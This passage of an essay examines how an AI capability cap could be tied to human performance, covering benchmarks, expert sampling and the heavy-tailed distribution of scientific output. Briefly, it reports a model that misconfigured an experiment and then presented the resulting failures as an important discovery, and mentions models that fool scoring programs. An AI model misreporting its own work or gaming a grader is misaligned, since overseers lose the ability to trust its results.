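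A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase in a year. If that rate continued, evaluators in late 2027 would need tasks of around 270 hours, and each recruit would have to spend almost seven weeks on one. Long before then, it may be impractical to pay enough people to keep the baseline current.

A horizon of 27 hours also doesn't mean that a system is as good as a human at 27-hour tasks, since people fail long tasks too. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues for comparing an agent's success rate with the human success rate at each task length, rather than with a fixed 50 per cent. For a cap, this is the right comparison in principle. If only 30 per cent of experts finish a three-day task, a system that finishes it 45 per cent of the time outperforms them, even though its 50 per cent horizon is under three days. But the comparison relies on human success rates, which METR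 distrusts because poorly motivated people gave up.

The horizons may also overstate what AI systems can do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates extrapolated from benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's data on how their own staff use AI. At 80 per cent success, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as in Google's. Naam argues against forecasts of imminent superintelligence, and the two kinds of data cover different tasks. Still, METR gives similar warnings. Its tasks have clear goals that a computer can check, and it has found that agents do worse when the work is messier or when a person judges the whole result.

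### Ordinary jobs

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own staff's work, including designing graphics, planning research and running pilot experiments. People graded the output against the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the first round, in October 2026, each meeting 65 per cent of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had submitted it.

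Newer models took the test in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent. But two Claude models reached the level of a contractor on one task, analysing a data centre. If the cap were "a worker who does this job", the same output would therefore have reached it or fallen short depending on whether that worker was an Epoch employee or a contractor.

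Epoch's employee standard is what managers expect, which can be higher than what staff deliver on an average day. Epoch also dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. That was sensible for a test of what remains to be automated, but it means the scores cover only the harder part of the job.

Tests across many occupations give widely different results. For *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI collected tasks in 44 occupations from professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Other professionals then compared a human's work with a model's without knowing which was which. The best model won or tied in just under half of the comparisons in September 2025, and by December OpenAI reported 71 per cent for GPT-5.2. If the professionals were a fair sample of their occupations, a system that beat them 71 per cent of the time would rank,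 on average, at about their 71st percentile. OpenAI's figure includes ties, so the true rank would be lower.

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete whole freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and web apps, at least as well as a paid professional did. When the test came out, the best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. Fable 5 has since reached 15.8 per cent, roughly double the figure for Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.8, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

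Both tests use an experienced professional as the reference human. The models took them at different times, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but Fable 5 scored far lower than GPT-5.2 despite being much newer. The choice of tasks explains more of that difference than a choice between median and expert workers could. A GDPval task usually requires one document or spreadsheet and comes with the files needed to make it, while a freelance client expects a finished product that works.

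### Judging research

Scientists spend much of their time deciding what to work on. *Research taste* is skill at choosing research directions and experiments, and at learning from the results. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research as experienced researchers do.

The language model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. The model being tested has to pick the proposal that researcher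 preferred.

Other researchers agreed with the preferred choice 77 per cent of the time, while models scored between 41 and 60 per cent. Tossing a coin for all 92 pairs would give a score between 40 and 60 per cent about 19 times out of 20, so only the top model, Fable 5, did even slightly better than chance. The human figure comes from 85 pairs, which gives a margin of error of about nine points either way, and the real margin is wider because the same proposals appear in several pairs. The researchers' lead over most models is unlikely to be luck, but their lead over Fable 5 is less certain.

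Before the discussions, and without any filter for confidence, the researchers agreed with one another only 53 per cent of the time. The 77 per cent therefore describes researchers who had talked with a colleague, which the models could not do, on pairs where someone had a strong opinion. A cap set at that level would reflect two people working together on easier questions than those the researchers started with.

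A more serious problem for a cap is that the answer key consists of researchers' opinions. A model with better judgement than any of the ten researchers would lose marks whenever it was right and they were wrong. An inspector could therefore use Baig and colleagues' test to detect a model that falls short of researchers, but never one that has surpassed them.

*TastyBench* scored models on predicting how fast a paper gathers citations, a measure that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of a proposal. The models did badly. Its creators suspect that citations are a poor measure of good research, though, and a fashionable topic can attract many citations to weak papers.

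METR's November update supports the same conclusion as TASTE. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Mathematics

An open mathematical problem provides an expert baseline without any recruitment, because every mathematician who tried it has failed. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), posted on the forum LessWrong by the user djbinder, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. In early December 2026, it counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four.

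Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. These shares don't support the idea that the machines were only good at searching for counterexamples, which can require more patience than insight.

On this kind of task, AI systems have surpassed the best humans, so they exceed any percentile a regulator might choose. Some of the 32 problems might have stayed unsolved only because no good mathematician had a free year to spend on them, but that explanation is weak for problems that hundreds of papers mention.

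Yet the same systems fail at work that employers expect of ordinary staff. GPT-6 Astra had helped to solve long-standing open problems before its release, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that it scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. But when Epoch asked it to run a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, and 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important discovery about the models, whereas a supervisor would expect a new research assistant to check the settings first.

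GPT-6 Astra exceeds a cap applied to each task because of its mathematics, however badly it runs experiments, but it might stay within a cap on average performance. An inspector who tested only office work would find it comparable to a flawed junior employee, while one who tested only mathematics would find it better than any human who has lived.

### Why the best people are missing from the sample

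Evaluators can estimate a profession's median performance from a few dozen recruits, but a sample that small will probably miss its top performers. If a share *p* of a population belongs to an elite group, the chance that *n* people drawn at random include at least one member is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 61 people, the number of experts in RE-Bench, the chance of including anyone from the top 0.1 per cent is 1 − 0.999^61, or about 6 per cent.

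| Group the evaluator wants | Chance that 61 recruits include a member | Recruits needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 99.8% | 29 |
| Top 1% | 46% | 299 |
| Top 0.1% | 6% | 2,995 |
| One in a million | 0.006% | about 3 million |

At eight hours each, 2,995 recruits would work about 24,000 hours, or roughly twelve years of full-time work for one person. Many specialised professions don't have 3,000 members, let alone three million. Real samples may also be less likely to include the best people than the table suggests, because those people are usually the busiest and the least likely to volunteer.

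RE-Bench's 71 attempts covered seven problems, so only about ten of the 61 participants tried each one. The best of ten people drawn at random from a group stands, on average, at about the group's 91st percentile. A report that a system "beat the best human" on one of these problems therefore means that it beat someone in roughly the top tenth of the group.

Testing more people also makes it harder to recognise the exceptional person among them. If 3,000 people each take a test once, the top scorer was probably both very good and lucky. The evaluator would have to retest the top scorers several times on new tasks to separate skill from luck.

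Instead of sampling at random, an evaluator can invite people already famous for their skill. This works where the best humans have competed for years under known rules, as in chess or programming contests, and open problems serve a similar purpose in mathematics. For other work, such as managing a laboratory or planning a chemical synthesis, the evaluator has to rely on prizes, job titles and reputation, which are also credentials, though rarer.

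An evaluator could also test ordinary experts and extrapolate upwards from their scores. With 61 scores, the evaluator can estimate the middle of the distribution well but the top only poorly, because two curves that fit the data equally well can give quite different estimates of the best person in a thousand.

A test can also be too easy to measure the best performers. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, compares the number of actions a player needs with a human baseline. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, as saying that the model beat the baseline on 96 per cent of levels. Its overall score was 99.9 per cent. Once a system scores close to the maximum, the test can't show how much better it is than the people who set the baseline.

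### When a score understates what a system can do

Safety filters can make a system score below its ability. SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter, runs a test called GDPx that covers fields such as chip design, law and biology but has no human baseline. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, found that filters on Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra sometimes blocked tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. The models got no credit for those tasks, whether or not they could have done them. An inspector might therefore judge such a model less skilled than a biologist because a filter blocked its answers, and someone who removed the filter would regain access to the skill.

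Scores also depend on settings and wording. On TASTE, Fable 5 scored 48 per cent at low reasoning effort, about what guessing would achieve, and 60 per cent at the highest, the best result of any model. Many models also gave too much weight to the question that had prompted each proposal, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, scores on the affected pairs rose by 17 percentage points, as much as the gap between Fable 5 and the human experts, though there were only 18 such pairs.

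To try to limit this problem, METR first adjusts the software around a model using a small set of practice tasks. It then runs each real task six times and checks that the model had enough room to finish. People also inspect suspicious runs for cheating, because a model that fools the scoring program gets too high a score.

These precautions matter more for a cap than for most uses of a test. A company deciding whether to buy a model can stop testing once the model succeeds. An inspector has to establish that the model *can't* exceed the reference human, and a low score shows only that it didn't with the prompts, tools and settings the inspector tried. The inspector therefore needs access to a version without refusals, at the highest effort setting, and enough time to look for better prompts than the developer's own. If a user finds a better prompt a month after the inspection, the system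 may cross the cap even though nobody has changed the model.

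## How far the best researchers are above typical ones

Evaluators rarely test the best researchers, so estimates of how far these researchers are above their colleagues come mostly from counts of papers and citations. These counts are a standard example of a *heavy-tailed distribution*, in which a small share of people accounts for a large share of the total.

For a capability cap, the cause of the gap in scientific output matters as much as its size. Suppose a top scientist produces twenty times as much as a typical one. If the difference comes from a better mind, a cap at the top scientist's level allows a far more capable system than a cap at the typical level. The two caps are much closer together if most of the gap comes from luck, a bigger laboratory or a famous name.

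### A century of counting papers

The statistician Alfred Lotka counted how many papers individual chemists and physicists had published. In *The Frequency Distribution of Scientific Productivity* (1926), he reported that the number of people with *n* papers falls roughly as 1/*n*². For every 100 authors with one paper, there are about 25 with two, 11 with three and one with ten. The formula implies that about 61 per cent of authors publish only one paper.

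Research output is also very unequal in newer counts. *Top Research Performance Over Time* (Kwiek and Roszka, 2024) covers 152,043 Polish scientists and their 587,558 articles from 1992 to 2021. It ranks them within each of 15 disciplines and five six-year periods, giving more weight to articles in prestigious journals. The top 1 per cent produced 10.1 to 11.6 per cent of the national total, and the top 10 per cent produced 43.8 to 46.6 per cent. An average member of the top 1 per cent therefore published about 12 times as much as an average scientist outside it.

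These shares barely changed while the number of scientists quadrupled, and dividing the credit for each article among its coauthors made little difference. The shares varied more between disciplines. The top tenth wrote 52 to 62 per cent of articles in pharmacology, but 36 to 42 per cent in mathematics.

The "typical" scientist in these figures is often a beginner. In the last period, 58 per cent of the Polish sample had been publishing for less than ten years, so part of the gap is between professors with large groups and people who have just finished a doctorate. Comparing people at the same career stage would be a better basis for setting a cap.

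High output could also just mean many trivial papers, so Kwiek and Roszka (2026), in *Top performers and top journals*, checked where the most productive tenth of scientists published. The share of their papers in the highest-ranked tenth of journals was typically two to three times other scientists' share. But the measure used to pick the most productive tenth already gave extra weight to papers in top journals, which weakens this result. The gap has also narrowed in some fields. In biochemistry and genetics, the shares were 31 per cent for the most productive tenth and 14 per cent for other scientists in the 1990s, and 34 and 28 per cent in the latest period.

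### Cooks and geneticists

Workers in most jobs differ much less in output than researchers do. In *How much does performance differ between people?*, Max Daniel and Benjamin Todd review evidence from many occupations. They model jobs such as cooking with a bell curve whose standard deviation is 32 per cent of the average. They report that the top 1 per cent of applicants account for 3.7 per cent of output, but this figure seems to be twice what it should be. On that curve, the average person in the top 1 per cent produces about 1.85 times the overall average, so the group's share is about 1.9 per cent, which makes the contrast with science stronger.

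Aguinis, O'Boyle and colleagues (2016), in *Cumulative Advantage*, studied why productivity is so unequal in some jobs. They compared 229 datasets covering about 625,000 people, including politicians, film directors and factory workers. Fifty-four of the datasets count researchers' journal articles. In genetics, for example, the median author had one article and the most prolific had 120. Exceptionally productive people were more common in jobs that gave people more autonomy and in jobs where past success made the next success easier. They were less common where something limited how much anyone could produce.

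On an assembly line that moves at a fixed speed, the best worker produces little more than the worst, so it hardly matters whether an AI's cap is set at the level of a typical worker or the best one. The choice matters far more in research, because there is no such limit on how useful a paper can be.

### Small advantages that multiply

William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, found that some people in research laboratories published at least 50 times as fast as others. In *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957), he pointed out that nobody can run or talk 50 times as fast as a colleague, and proposed that research output depends on several abilities multiplied together.

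His example has eight factors: finding a good problem, working on it, recognising a worthwhile result, knowing when to stop, writing well, profiting from criticism, being determined to submit the paper, and persisting with revisions. Someone who is 50 per cent better than a colleague at all eight will produce about 26 times as much (1.5^8). A 10 per cent advantage in each only about doubles output.

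If this model is right, the loophole in the legal-brief example, where a system matches a different person at each step, is very large in research. Many people are 50 per cent better than a typical researcher at one of the eight steps, but a system that was 50 per cent better at all eight would produce 26 times as much as a typical researcher.

Small differences in reliability can produce large differences in output when one failure ruins the whole job. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* calls this "o-ring production", after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Suppose an experiment has ten steps and every one must succeed. A scientist who gets each step right 90 per cent of the time completes 35 per cent of experiments. One who gets each step right 95 per cent of the time completes 60 per cent, and one who does so 99 per cent of the time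 completes 90 per cent.

Shockley's model also predicts that output is *lognormal*, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. Because the model multiplies factors together, the logarithm of output is the sum of the factors' logarithms, and the sum of many unrelated quantities tends towards a bell curve. The spread depends on σ, the standard deviation of log output. If σ is 1, someone one standard deviation above the median on the log scale produces *e* (about 2.7) times as much as the median person.

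The share of total output that comes from the top fraction of people is

share = Φ(σ − *z*),

where *z* is the number of standard deviations that marks the start of that fraction, and Φ gives the proportion of a bell curve below a given point. For the top 1 per cent, *z* is 2.33. With σ = 1, the share is Φ(−1.33), or about 9 per cent. The 99.9th percentile is 3.09 standard deviations above the median, so that person produces e^3.09, or about 22 times as much as the median person. The average is 1.65 times the median, so the same person produces only about 13 times the average. Reports that give a multiple without saying which of the two it refers to can easily mislead.

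The Polish figures are close to a lognormal distribution with σ = 1.1, in which the top 1 per cent would produce 11 per cent of the total and the top 10 per cent would produce 43 per cent.

Multiplying factors doesn't always produce large gaps, however. One reader of Daniel and Todd multiplied two factors that each followed a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, as on an IQ scale. The top 1 per cent accounted for only 1.6 per cent of the total. A heavy tail requires many factors or large differences in each, so the fact that research takes both intelligence and effort doesn't by itself imply one.

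### The best who ever lived

The other common description of unequal output is a *power law*, in which the proportion of people with output *x* is

*p*(*x*) ∝ *x*^(−α).

Lotka's formula is a power law with exponent α = 2, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. If α is 3, a quarter of the people who reach any given level of output in the tail also reach twice that level. On a lognormal curve, that fraction falls as output rises. With σ = 1, about a third of the people who produce at least twice the median also produce at least four times the median, but only about a tenth of those who produce at least 16 times the median reach 32 times.

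The table shows how far apart the two curves can be for the most exceptional people, with output given as a multiple of the median. The first column uses the bell curve for cooks, and the power law applies from the median upwards.

| Position | Bell curve | Lognormal, σ = 1 | Power law, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.4 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| Top 1% | 1.7 | 10 | 7 |
| Top 0.1% | 2.0 | 22 | 22 |
| One in a million | 2.5 | 116 | 707 |
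| One in 10 million | 2.7 | 181 | 2,236 |

The lognormal and the power law give the same estimate at the 99.9th percentile, but for the best of ten million people, the power law's estimate is 12 times as large. A cap at "the best scientist who ever lived" would therefore set a very uncertain limit, even if everyone agreed on how to measure science. A cap at the 99th percentile would avoid this problem because there are enough people at that level to count.

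The published evidence can't settle whether a power law or a lognormal fits better. Aguinis and colleagues found an average exponent (α) of about 3.36 across their 229 data sets, but they use "power law" loosely, for any distribution that a small elite clearly dominates. Their fits often cover only the upper part of the data. Fourteen of the 54 exponents for researchers are exactly 3.50, which looks like the largest value their software would try, so the true tails in those fields may be thinner. 80,000 Hours warns that many papers don't distinguish between the two curves, and judges that a lognormal usually fits better.

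### Luck and a stable difference between people

In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, Roberta Sinatra and colleagues tried to measure how much of the inequality in citations is luck. They used publication records from several disciplines and fitted their main model to 2,887 physicists who had published regularly for at least 20 years. They measured a paper's impact by how many citations it had received after ten years.

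"Quantifying the Evolution of Individual Scientific Impact" found that a scientist's most-cited paper is equally likely to be any of the papers they publish, from the first to the last. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for the first paper he published, while John Fenn did his prize-winning work late in his career, after Yale had forced him to retire. Scientists are more likely to publish their most-cited paper in the first 20 years of their careers only because they write more papers then.

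Sinatra and colleagues tested and rejected a simple explanation for this randomness, that every paper has the same chance of becoming a hit, whoever writes it, and successful scientists just publish more. That model gave the wrong relationship between the number of papers and the size of the biggest hit. It also failed to explain why the biggest hits came from people whose other papers did well too.

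Their better model gives each scientist *i* a constant factor *Q*. The impact of a paper is

*c* = *Q*(*i*) × *p*,

where *p* is the luck of that particular paper, drawn from the same distribution for everyone. On a log scale, they estimated the variance of luck at 0.93 and the variance of *Q* at 0.21. Luck therefore explains about four-fifths of the variation between single papers.

Over a career, most of the luck averages out. The standard deviation of luck is about 124 per cent of its mean for one paper, but about 23 per cent for the average of 28 papers, roughly the median career in the sample. *Q* stays the same from paper to paper, and its standard deviation across researchers is about 48 per cent of its mean. Over a career of that length, *Q* therefore varies about twice as much between researchers as their average luck does.

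Daniel and Todd used these estimates to calculate how far the best scientists are above the median. At the 99.9th percentile, *Q* is 4.1 times the median, the number of papers is 5.9 times the median, and total career citations are 14 times the median. Each measure is ranked separately, so a scientist at the 99.9th percentile for *Q* may not be at that percentile for papers or citations.

The difference between 4.1 and 14 matters for a cap. If the cap limits the quality of each piece of work, a top physicist sets it about four times as high as a typical established physicist would. If it limits total output, the top physicist sets it much higher, because the number of papers also counts. A developer can raise the number of papers by adding computers.

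Luck also makes it risky to set a cap by people's greatest achievements. In this model, the median scientist's best paper out of 28 gets nearly seven times as many citations as their median paper. It would also get more than the median paper of a scientist whose *Q* is at the 99.9th percentile. A rule that forbade work "better than the best paper by a typical scientist" would therefore permit a system to produce work as good as that paper every day, which no human can do.

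*Q* measures ability together with anything else that stays with a scientist and raises citations, such as a well-funded laboratory or a reputation that makes people read the next paper. The assumption that *Q* stays constant is also too simple, because Liu and colleagues (2018) found that scientists have "hot streaks", short periods in which several of their papers do unusually well.

Even so, high performance lasts longer than it would by luck alone. Reviewing earlier work, Kwiek and Roszka report that 66 per cent of top performers in French physics remained top performers over 12 years. In Italy, 35 per cent remained at the top over ten years. If a country chose its top tenth at random each time, only 10 per cent of them would stay there. Among 324,463 scientists with long careers in 38 countries, hardly anyone moved between the bottom and top productivity classes.

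### How success feeds itself

Differences in performance can persist without any lasting difference in ability. In *cumulative advantage*, a small early lead brings resources and opportunities that make the lead larger. Aguinis and colleagues give an example from American football, where a receiver who has caught many passes gets more of them because the quarterback trusts him, even if he gets no faster. Similarly, a young scientist with one famous paper may attract better students and win grants more easily. If her output therefore grew 5 per cent a year relative to an equally able colleague's, it would be 2.7 times as large after 20 years.

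The sociologist Robert Merton described a related bias in 1968 and called it the Matthew effect, in which eminent scientists get more credit than unknown ones for comparable work. Because this bias directly affects citations, it could give an eminent scientist a higher *Q* than an unknown one whose papers are just as good.

Cumulative advantage should make scientists of the same age more unequal as they get older, but it can't explain why some stand out from the start. Some sociologists explain this with the "sacred spark" theory, that a few people simply have more talent or drive. *The European research elite* (2025), a study of highly productive academics in 11 countries, found that institutional conditions did little to predict who belonged to the top group, and interpreted this as support for the theory. But the theory covers drive as well as ability, and giving a machine a scientist's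 drive would mainly make it work longer hours.

Research on American universities, however, suggests that academics at prestigious universities publish more papers largely because they have extra labour, rather than greater talent. According to *Young Male and Female Scientists* (2023), Zhang and colleagues (2022) examined data on 78,000 academics in 25 disciplines. They matched pairs of mid-career researchers in which one moved to a university with more funded students and postdocs, and the other to a university with fewer. Academics at prestigious universities had larger groups, so their names appeared on more papers.

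*Foreign-trained faculty and the collaborative organization of high-impact U.S. science* (2026) also found a strong link between workplace and impact. Academics who had trained abroad wrote more of the most-cited 1 per cent of papers than those who had trained in the United States, but the gap was 96 per cent smaller among people of the same rank in the same field, university and year. Comparing a star at Harvard with an average academic elsewhere therefore mixes differences between the people with differences between their posts. The finding doesn't prove that the workplace causes the success, since the best universities also hire people who already do better work.

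A system capped at the level of an elite scientist would have the scientist's abilities but not automatically the laboratory, postdocs or reputation. If those resources account for much of the scientist's output, the system would at first produce much less. Its owner could then raise its output by supplying them, without any change in the system's ability.

### What a hundredfold salary means

Differences in pay among AI researchers may greatly overstate differences in ability, since pay can differ a hundredfold even if ability differs very little. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) estimates that the best-paid earn over $30 million a year, more than ten times as much as most colleagues at the same companies and over a hundred times as much as an average AI postdoc.

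Small differences in ability can lead to large differences in reward, which the economist Sherwin Rosen called the superstar effect. It needs a large market for one person's work, and it needs quality that buyers can't replace with quantity. Usain Bolt won the 100 metres at the 2012 Olympics by 0.12 seconds, just over 1 per cent, but got far more attention and money than the runner-up. Two slower runners can't combine to match a faster one. The best plumber can't earn so much more than the rest, because plumbers serve one customer at a time.

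In AI research, a small advantage in skill can be worth a lot, because an improvement to one model can reach almost a billion users and a company has only enough computing power for a limited number of large experiments. Suppose it can run ten, and a top researcher would learn something useful from three of them while a very good colleague would learn something from two. Hiring more people like the colleague may only produce the same two insights. The third could be worth millions to the company, even though the top researcher's success rate is only one and a half times as high.

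Epoch AI points out that top researchers also bring trade secrets and often manage teams, and that companies racing each other may overpay. Salaries are therefore a poor measure of a researcher's ability, and a regulator who set a cap by salary band would probably place the bands much too far apart. But a small difference in research taste can be very valuable when experiments are scarce, so an AI system that slightly exceeded the cap could be very valuable too.

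### When star scientists die

Publication records can't show what would have happened without the top scientists, so economists have looked for events that removed some of them for reasons unrelated to their work.

In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang studied 112 eminent life scientists who died early and unexpectedly. They compared the stars' coauthors with similar scientists whose own star coauthors were still alive. After the death, the coauthors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8 per cent on average and didn't recover. The losses depended on how closely a coauthor's ideas were related to the star's, rather than on whether the two had worked in the same building.

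For a star with 40 active coauthors, that would add up to losing the work of two or three of them, on top of the star's own. This loss is substantial, but much smaller than it would be if a genius made everyone nearby brilliant. It is also a lower limit on the star's influence, because the surviving coauthors kept what they had already learned from the star.

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin then studied what happened to the fields of 452 stars who died early. The stars' collaborators published less in the field afterwards, but scientists who had never worked with the star published over 8 per cent more. These newcomers drew on different earlier research, and an unusually large share of their papers became highly cited.

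When a star researcher dies, the field may lose less than the star's publication list suggests, because the star had been discouraging others from entering. But the newcomers could build on the star's discoveries, and no study of deaths can count the discoveries the star would have made next. A star's share of a field's papers therefore isn't a good estimate of how much the field would lose without that person.

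### The dismissals in Nazi Germany

In 1933 the Nazi government began removing Jewish and politically unwelcome academics from German universities. More than a tenth of physicists and chemists and nearly a fifth of mathematicians lost their posts. Some departments lost several of the world's best scientists while others lost nobody, so Fabian Waldinger could compare the people who stayed in each kind of department.

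*Peer Effects in Science* (2012) found that the number and quality of colleagues who left a department had no measurable effect on the output of those who stayed, even when the colleagues who left were very distinguished. Similarly, evidence from the deaths of star scientists suggests that working near a star mattered little.

The dismissals hurt students far more. *Quality Matters* (2010), Waldinger's study of doctoral students in mathematics, used the dismissals to estimate how much good professors help their students. When the quality of a department's professors was one standard deviation higher, its students were 13 percentage points more likely to publish their dissertation in a top journal and 10 points more likely to become full professors.

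In *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016), Waldinger compared the dismissals with the Allied bombing of university buildings. Losing 10 per cent of its scientists lowered a department's output by about 0.2 standard deviations, and the damage lasted for decades. Losing 10 per cent of its buildings lowered output by about 0.05 standard deviations, and the department recovered. Dismissing stars was especially harmful because they had attracted other good scientists.

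Losing one top researcher may do little harm in the next few years but a lot over the following generation. For a cap, it matters whether a machine can replace the researcher's teaching and recruiting as well as their papers. A system that matched a great mathematician's proofs might add less than the mathematician did if nobody learned from it. If it could also teach, it could have thousands of students at once, which a cap based only on the quality of its proofs would not take into account.

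### Talent at seventeen

The International Mathematical Olympiad measures ability before a scientific career begins. Teenagers attempt six problems for up to 42 points. Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaulé linked contestants' scores to their later careers in mathematics.

Daniel and Todd report that each extra point scored at the International Mathematical Olympiad was associated with 2.6 per cent more mathematical publications and 4.5 per cent more citations. A ten-point lead would predict about 29 per cent more publications and 55 per cent more citations. Gold medallists were also about a hundred times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, as people with a doctorate from one of the ten best programmes.

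The pattern held when Agarwal and Gaulé compared people who competed in the same year and later earned doctorates from the same university, so better graduate schools can't explain most of it. These contestants were already among the best young mathematicians in their countries, which means differences in ability matter even within a tiny elite. Someone who scores 42 would set a noticeably higher ceiling than someone who scores 25, even though most people would call both brilliant.

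This is a correlation, and winning a medal can itself help a career. Circumstances also made a large difference. Agarwal and Gaulé found that contestants from low-income countries later produced 34 per cent fewer publications and received 56 per cent fewer citations than contestants from rich countries with the same score. By the estimate above, that citation gap is about as large as the one associated with a 19-point difference in Olympiad score. The best mathematicians on record are therefore probably not the most able people who could have become mathematicians, so a cap based on them may be below the limit of human ability.

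### Who will be exceptional

All these findings depend on whether performance is measured after the work is done or predicted beforehand, which Daniel and Todd call *ex-post* and *ex-ante* performance. In a lottery, for example, one ticket holder ends up with nearly all the money, but every ticket was worth the same before the draw. Among companies that the start-up investor Y Combinator funded, the top 0.5 per cent account for more than two-thirds of the total value, but that doesn't show that anyone could have picked them at the start.

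Daniel and Todd think science is the clearest case in which large differences are partly predictable. Estimates of *Q* from a scientist's early papers help predict Nobel Prizes, and do so better than total citations. But the predictions are far from reliable. When Sinatra and colleagues used a scientist's first 20 papers to predict a standard citation score, they missed by more than two standard deviations for about 40 per cent of the most prolific scientists. Daniel and Todd concluded that large, predictable differences are probably common in complex work, though their review made them slightly less confident of this.

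One reader of Daniel and Todd's post objected that an author who stays on the bestseller list 25 times as long as the median bestselling author probably isn't 25 times as talented. The author and the marketing team may be only slightly better, in a market where the winner takes most of the sales. Citations work similarly, because people keep citing the same paper even if the next best is almost as good. Daniel and Todd agreed and said they hadn't meant to attribute the whole difference to talent.

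Another reader thought the work itself should have been studied rather than its success. If a funder passes over the best scientist and supports the second best, the work may be nearly as good, and the best scientist can build on it anyway, so a thousand extra citations don't justify a thousand times the money. Daniel answered that someone who wants to improve the world should care about results, whatever causes them. That is reasonable for a charity hiring staff, but the objection is stronger for someone setting a cap, because a cap limits what a system can do rather than how famous it becomes.

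Readers also disagreed about whether anyone can predict success. One doubted that even venture capitalists can, despite their money and strong incentives. Another replied with data from a Canadian programme that rates inventions for a small fee. Many inventors go ahead despite a bad rating, so the ratings can be checked against what happened. Of the inventions with the highest rating, 55 per cent succeeded commercially, compared with none of those with the lowest. The raters could identify the top few per cent but had trouble ranking the inventions just below them.

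A developer who wants to train a system on the work of the best scientists faces the same difficulty. Established stars are easy to find, but their records partly reflect luck, so their next papers will on average be less impressive than the ones that made them famous. If the developer instead recruits promising 30-year-olds, some will turn out to be ordinary and one might become the best in the field. The cap would then be higher than the developer intended, and the developer might not find out for twenty years.

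## What many copies of a top scientist would be worth

If engineers built software with exactly the abilities of a brilliant scientist, a company could run a thousand copies of it, and every copy would stay within a cap set at her level. How much that cap protects anyone depends on how much each additional copy adds. Nobody has copied a scientist yet, so estimates of this come from thought experiments, small surveys and economic models.

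### Ems, clones and a country of geniuses

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson imagined an economy in which companies scan people's brains and run the simulations, or ems, as workers. Because copying an em costs little, employers can use copies of the best candidate for each job, and Hanson expected most ems to be copies of a few hundred of the most productive humans. If those humans include the best chip designer and the best lawyer, copies of one can design chips while copies of the other practice law. The economy as a whole would then work at a per-task ceiling, even though each em has only one person's abilities.

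Others have considered copying scientists biologically. *Taking Clones Seriously*, a forum post, asked whether a funder should study the costs and benefits of cloning von Neumann, but did not recommend cloning him. The idea came from a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, about the safety researcher Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky said that with "another 10 of him, something might go right".

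The clones would probably fall short of the originals. One reader assumed that intelligence is 80 per cent heritable and that von Neumann was five standard deviations above average, a level that about one person in 3.5 million reaches. They calculated that 12 per cent of his clones would match him. On those assumptions the correct figure is about 5 per cent, because luck affects both the original's development and the clone's, and the reader counted it only once. The average clone would be four standard deviations above average, a level that roughly 10,000 living Americans reach. Readers also pointed out that great achievement takes more than intelligence, and that a clone of Christiano might not want to work on AI safety.

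Software copies would avoid most of these problems. A copy of a trained adult scientist would keep her skills, her memories and the effects of any luck that shaped her brain, and it could start work the same day. It wouldn't inherit the luck that made some of her papers famous, so a thousand copies of a Nobel laureate wouldn't each make a prize-winning discovery.

The best-known version today comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he predicted "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" that would make 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten. According to *A Second Industrial Enlightenment*, he said in February 2026 that he was 90 per cent confident that such a country would exist within ten years. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, suggest discounting forecasts by the heads of AI companies,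 since optimism helps them raise money.

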